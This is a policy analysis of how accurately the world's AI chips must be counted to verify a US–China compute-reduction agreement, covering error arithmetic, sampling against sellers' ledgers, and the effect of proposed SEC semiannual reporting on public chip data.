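Suppose a country agrees to destroy 90% of its chips, but the count missed 5% of them. It destroys 90% of the counted 95%, which is 85.5% of the true stock. That leaves 14.5%, made up of 9.5% that the agreement allowed and 5% that nobody counted. The country ends up with 45% more computing power than the intended 10%.

In general, if *d* is the share to destroy and *u* is the uncounted share:

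surviving share = 1 − *d* × (1 − *u*)

| Share to destroy | Intended to survive | Survives if 5% is uncounted | Excess over the intended amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 75% | 25% | 28.75% | 15% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 45% |
| 99% | 1% | 5.95% | 495% |

The deeper the cut, the more accurate the count has to be. To keep the excess below a tenth after a 90% cut, the count can miss at most 1.1% of the stock.

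Overcounting chips also causes problems. If the agreement sets the amount to destroy from an estimate that is 5% too high, the country must destroy 94.5% of its real stock and keeps only 5.5%. It would object, but it would struggle to prove that the extra chips never existed. If one country's stock were overestimated by 5% and another's underestimated by 5%, the first would keep 5.5% and the second 14.5%, changing their relative strength by a factor of 2.6.

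An agreed count of chips is usually compared to nuclear arms control, but even old GPUs can do useful work, whereas warheads beyond what a country needs for deterrence have almost no civilian value. A government would therefore have an economic reason to hold chips back, even if it had no plans for a forbidden training run.

### Percentages and numbers of chips

A world count accurate to within 5% could be off by more than Huawei's estimated output of Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's first estimate of the world's stock was 15 million H100e, and 5% of that is 750,000 H100e. Its central estimate for Huawei's Ascend output in those two years is 710,000 H100e.

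Because the stock outside China is about ten times larger than the stock inside, a small percentage error in it can cover about as many chips as a large percentage error in China's. If Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling is right, about 18.2 million H100e were outside China at the end of 2025 and 1.8 million were inside. An error of 5% in either direction on the larger stock gives a range of 1.8 million H100e. Uncertainty about smuggling puts China's stock between 1.4 million and 2.8 million, a range of 1.4 million.

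The kind of agreement determines which error matters more. The table treats all chips outside China as American for simplicity, and the cap of 1 million H100e is only an illustration.

| Agreement | If 5% of the chips outside China are uncounted | If 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips in China are uncounted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio between the stocks | The ratio looks like 9.6 to 1 but is 10 to 1 | The ratio looks like 16 to 1 but is 10 to 1 |
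| Equal cap of 1 million H100e | The United States keeps 1.9 million | China keeps 1.7 million |
| Each side destroys 90% | The United States keeps 2.6 million instead of 1.8 million | China keeps 775,000 instead of 180,000 |

If an agreement sets a ratio, only percentage errors matter, so the uncertainty about China matters much more than the uncertainty about the United States. If it sets an equal cap, the number of chips matters, and a 5% error about the United States is slightly worse than missing all the smuggled chips at Epoch AI's central estimate. At the high end of Epoch AI's range, missing the smuggled chips would be worse.

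Under a destruction agreement, the United States would have reason to worry about China keeping more than four times the intended amount of computing power, which would cut the American lead from 10:1 to a little over 2:1. China would have reason to worry about an American excess of about 820,000 H100e, more than China's entire remaining stock.

An error of 5% is far too large for an agreement that bans secret training runs. Five percent of China's stock alone would be 90,000 H100e, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months. The limit of 16 H100e that Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored groups of chips would allow even less error.

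### What verification proposals ask for

Neither of the two main overviews of verification starts from published financial accounts. Baker and colleagues want companies to confidentially declare their ownership and use of large clusters. Other methods would then test whether the declarations are true and complete.

Baker and colleagues consider ownership less sensitive than use. A declaration of use would include model weights and algorithms, which a rival could exploit directly. A list of data centers could help an enemy choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A registry of individual chips would make checking easier, although Baker and colleagues don't consider it strictly necessary.

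Finding undeclared clusters is a separate task, and a cheater would exploit the part of the system least likely to catch it. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. Excellent records of American chip sales would therefore add little protection if either country could hide a cluster in some other way.

Baker and colleagues list open-source information, which would include company reports, as a supplement that is less robust than their six main methods. A country can use one of the six, national intelligence, without the other's consent, but third parties find the results hard to verify. So even if Washington knew Huawei's output to within 5%, as claimed, it might not be able to prove the figure without exposing its sources, and Beijing could deny it.

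Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain instead of searching for secret data centers. Secret sites may be hard to find, and distributed training could let many small sites work as one, but the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Inspectors would count the chips in declared data centers and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory. Export controls that concentrate chips in a few countries would make this easier, because fewer governments would have to take part.

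"Plan A" in the policy roadmap *AI 2040* also relies on both governments knowing where all AI chips are, so that neither has to trust the other. The plan can mostly ignore consumer devices, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, because training one frontier model on them would take about 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could organize in secret. This could change if production of consumer hardware grew a lot.

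### Checking chips against a seller's ledger

A chip seller's private records could be much more useful for verification than its public reports, because they presumably list individual shipments. Baker and colleagues suggest choosing chips at random and checking their locations and owners from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors who choose chips from a country's own declaration can learn only whether the declared chips exist. If they choose from the manufacturer's ledger, they can also find chips that someone bought and didn't declare.

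If a share *m* of the chips in the ledger is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips on a ledger are missing, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, whether the ledger lists a million chips or 20 million. Real inspections would need larger samples, because honest owners also lose, scrap and resell chips, and inspectors would have to distinguish a normal rate of losses from an abnormal one.

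Small hidden clusters are much harder to find in a large stock of chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. If every chip were an H100, inspectors would need to sample about 10,900 chips from the stock outside China to have the same 95% chance of finding one missing group of 5,000, but only about 1,100 from China's stock. The United States would face roughly ten times as many inspections for the same assurance.

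Nvidia's sales records could also improve the count of China's chips. The first sale of a smuggled chip is usually legal, so it should appear in the records of Nvidia or a server maker. If the buyers couldn't produce the chips, inspectors would learn roughly how many were missing, and Beijing wouldn't have to admit anything. Inspectors still wouldn't know where the chips had gone, and the records might end at the first reseller.

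Huawei must have similar records of its Ascend chips, but Washington would find them harder to check. Inspectors would need to compare Huawei's records with SMIC's production records and with the stockpile of dies from TSMC, because a ledger that Huawei wrote for the inspectors would be weak evidence on its own.

### What each side would give up

China would have to reveal more that isn't already public than the United States would. Declaring Huawei's output would help Washington judge whether its export controls are working and where to tighten them. Declaring smuggled Nvidia chips could also expose the buyers and their supply routes.

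The United States would reveal less by declaring its total computing power, which anyone can already estimate, than by allowing inspections. Inspections would reveal the sites, the customers and possibly some chips that agencies bought for classified work. American cloud companies would also have to let inspectors into buildings that hold their customers' data.

Washington was never in a position to trade American companies' financial disclosures for Huawei's figures. The companies publish this information because investors are entitled to it, and keeping it secret would mean changing how the stock market works. The complaint that American openness gives something away has some force, because Beijing can estimate the American total without offering anything in return. But Washington could still offer unit counts, locations and access to ledgers, which would be much more useful to Beijing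 than another revenue figure.

Secrecy can also hurt China. If Washington couldn't verify a low figure, it might insist on a high one. If China had 1.8 million H100e but Washington based a 90% cut on an estimate of 2.8 million, China would have to destroy 2.5 million, more than it owned. If Washington's estimate were too low, secrecy would let China keep more than its share. Beijing can't be sure whether secrecy would help or hurt it, because it doesn't know Washington's private estimate.

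### Whether openness makes American declarations believable

Company reports could help Washington convince Beijing that an American declaration is honest. Nvidia, its suppliers and its customers published their figures over several years, mostly for investors and before any treaty required them. A false total would have to be consistent with the accounts of companies in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. Beijing could also check the total with the Chinese companies that supply American data centers.

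These records would reveal a large false declaration but not a small one. Uncertainty about prices alone is well above 5%, so a declaration that left out 5% of the stock would still fit the accounts. Chinese officials might also suspect that companies had omitted classified purchases, and the accounts can't completely rule that out.

An honest Chinese declaration would be harder to believe than an honest American one. If Huawei declared 400,000 H100e for 2025, Washington could compare the figure with Bernstein's estimate, which is about the same, or with SemiAnalysis's 560,000, but it would have no audited chip revenue to help it choose between the estimates. China could fix this by opening Huawei's and SMIC's past records. The older the records, the less reason anyone would have had to falsify them for a treaty.

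Old records cover too few of the chips for an agreed count, because most of the stock is less than a year old as long as sales grow this fast. Companies or governments might have begun adjusting recent records with an agreement in mind.

Agreed counting rules could settle some disputes that better evidence can't. New START, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Both sides accepted this inaccurate count because it was easy to apply. An AI agreement could similarly define a Blackwell package as one chip, fix the H100e value of each Ascend model, and presume that any chip in a seller's ledger still exists unless its owner can prove it was destroyed.

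### Records written for investors

Paul Atkins, who chairs the SEC, describes companies' legal duty as providing information that is "material to investors." That duty covers a chip count only if the count matters to investors. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, Atkins wants financial importance to investors to be the only standard for disclosure, and SEC staff are reviewing the rules on what companies must disclose outside their financial statements.

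A company can change its reporting in ways that make a chip count less reliable without breaking any rule. Nvidia had no duty to consider anyone counting GPUs when it stopped regularly reporting compute and networking revenue separately. A foreign government has no standing to demand an explanation, and an auditor who approves Nvidia's revenue has not checked how many chips it represents.

Investor reports can still serve as indirect evidence, and are most useful for catching errors in a count that comes from elsewhere. An agreement that used them as its main evidence would have to ask companies for more, such as certified chip counts by model and quarter, or access to the invoices behind the revenue.

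### Whether the openness will last

The SEC's May 2026 proposal to make quarterly reports optional is the most concrete threat to current disclosure. The half-yearly Form 10-S would require the same financial information and commentary as the quarterly form, but covering six months, according to the law firm Fenwick's *SEC Releases Proposed Semiannual Reporting Rule* (2026).

Any company that files with the SEC, whatever its size, could choose the new half-yearly form by ticking a box on its annual report, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon would all be eligible. Under the SEC's proposal, an independent auditor would review the half-yearly accounts without fully auditing them, and companies would have 40 or 45 days to file. Companies could still announce first- and third-quarter results voluntarily, according to Fenwick's *SEC Proposal Would Permit Optional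 Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S*.

The proposal had not become a rule by late November 2026. *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026), published on November 24, reports that a group of Wharton professors think the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms. The Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute also warn that half-yearly reports would widen information gaps and raise costs, according to *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026).

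Atkins argues that the present rules are too rigid and that companies and their investors should decide how often to report. Even if the SEC adopts the rule, it may not last. A&O Shearman doubts that all of the SEC's current reforms will survive a change of president, and the present administration is entering its final two years.

The main harm to a chip count would come from late figures, because so much of the stock is new. Merging two quarters would do little harm to an estimate of the total, since an analyst adds the quarters together anyway.

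Suppose companies take the full 40 days to file and sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year. Just before a quarterly report, the latest filed figures are about 4.3 months old and omit the most recent 28% of all computing power ever sold. Just before a half-yearly report, they are about 7.3 months old and omit 43%.

Voluntary announcements would fill much of this gap if companies kept making them, and investors would probably press Nvidia hard to do so. But its press releases carry less legal weight than filed reports, and analysts could lose the quarterly notes on unnamed large customers and on where buyers have their headquarters. They would also find it harder to see when one generation of chips replaced another, which affects the average price.

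Companies might also choose different reporting schedules. Persson (2026) warns in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back* that more options could make the market less standardized. If Nvidia reported every six months and Microsoft every quarter, analysts could compare Nvidia's filed sales with Microsoft's filed spending only twice a year.

American companies would still be more open than Huawei after the change. TSMC would still publish its revenue every month under Taiwan's rules, and a reader in Beijing could use it to follow the direction of Nvidia's sales between reports. But the count would depend more on TSMC, whose accounts don't separate AI chips from other products, and less on the companies that sell the chips.
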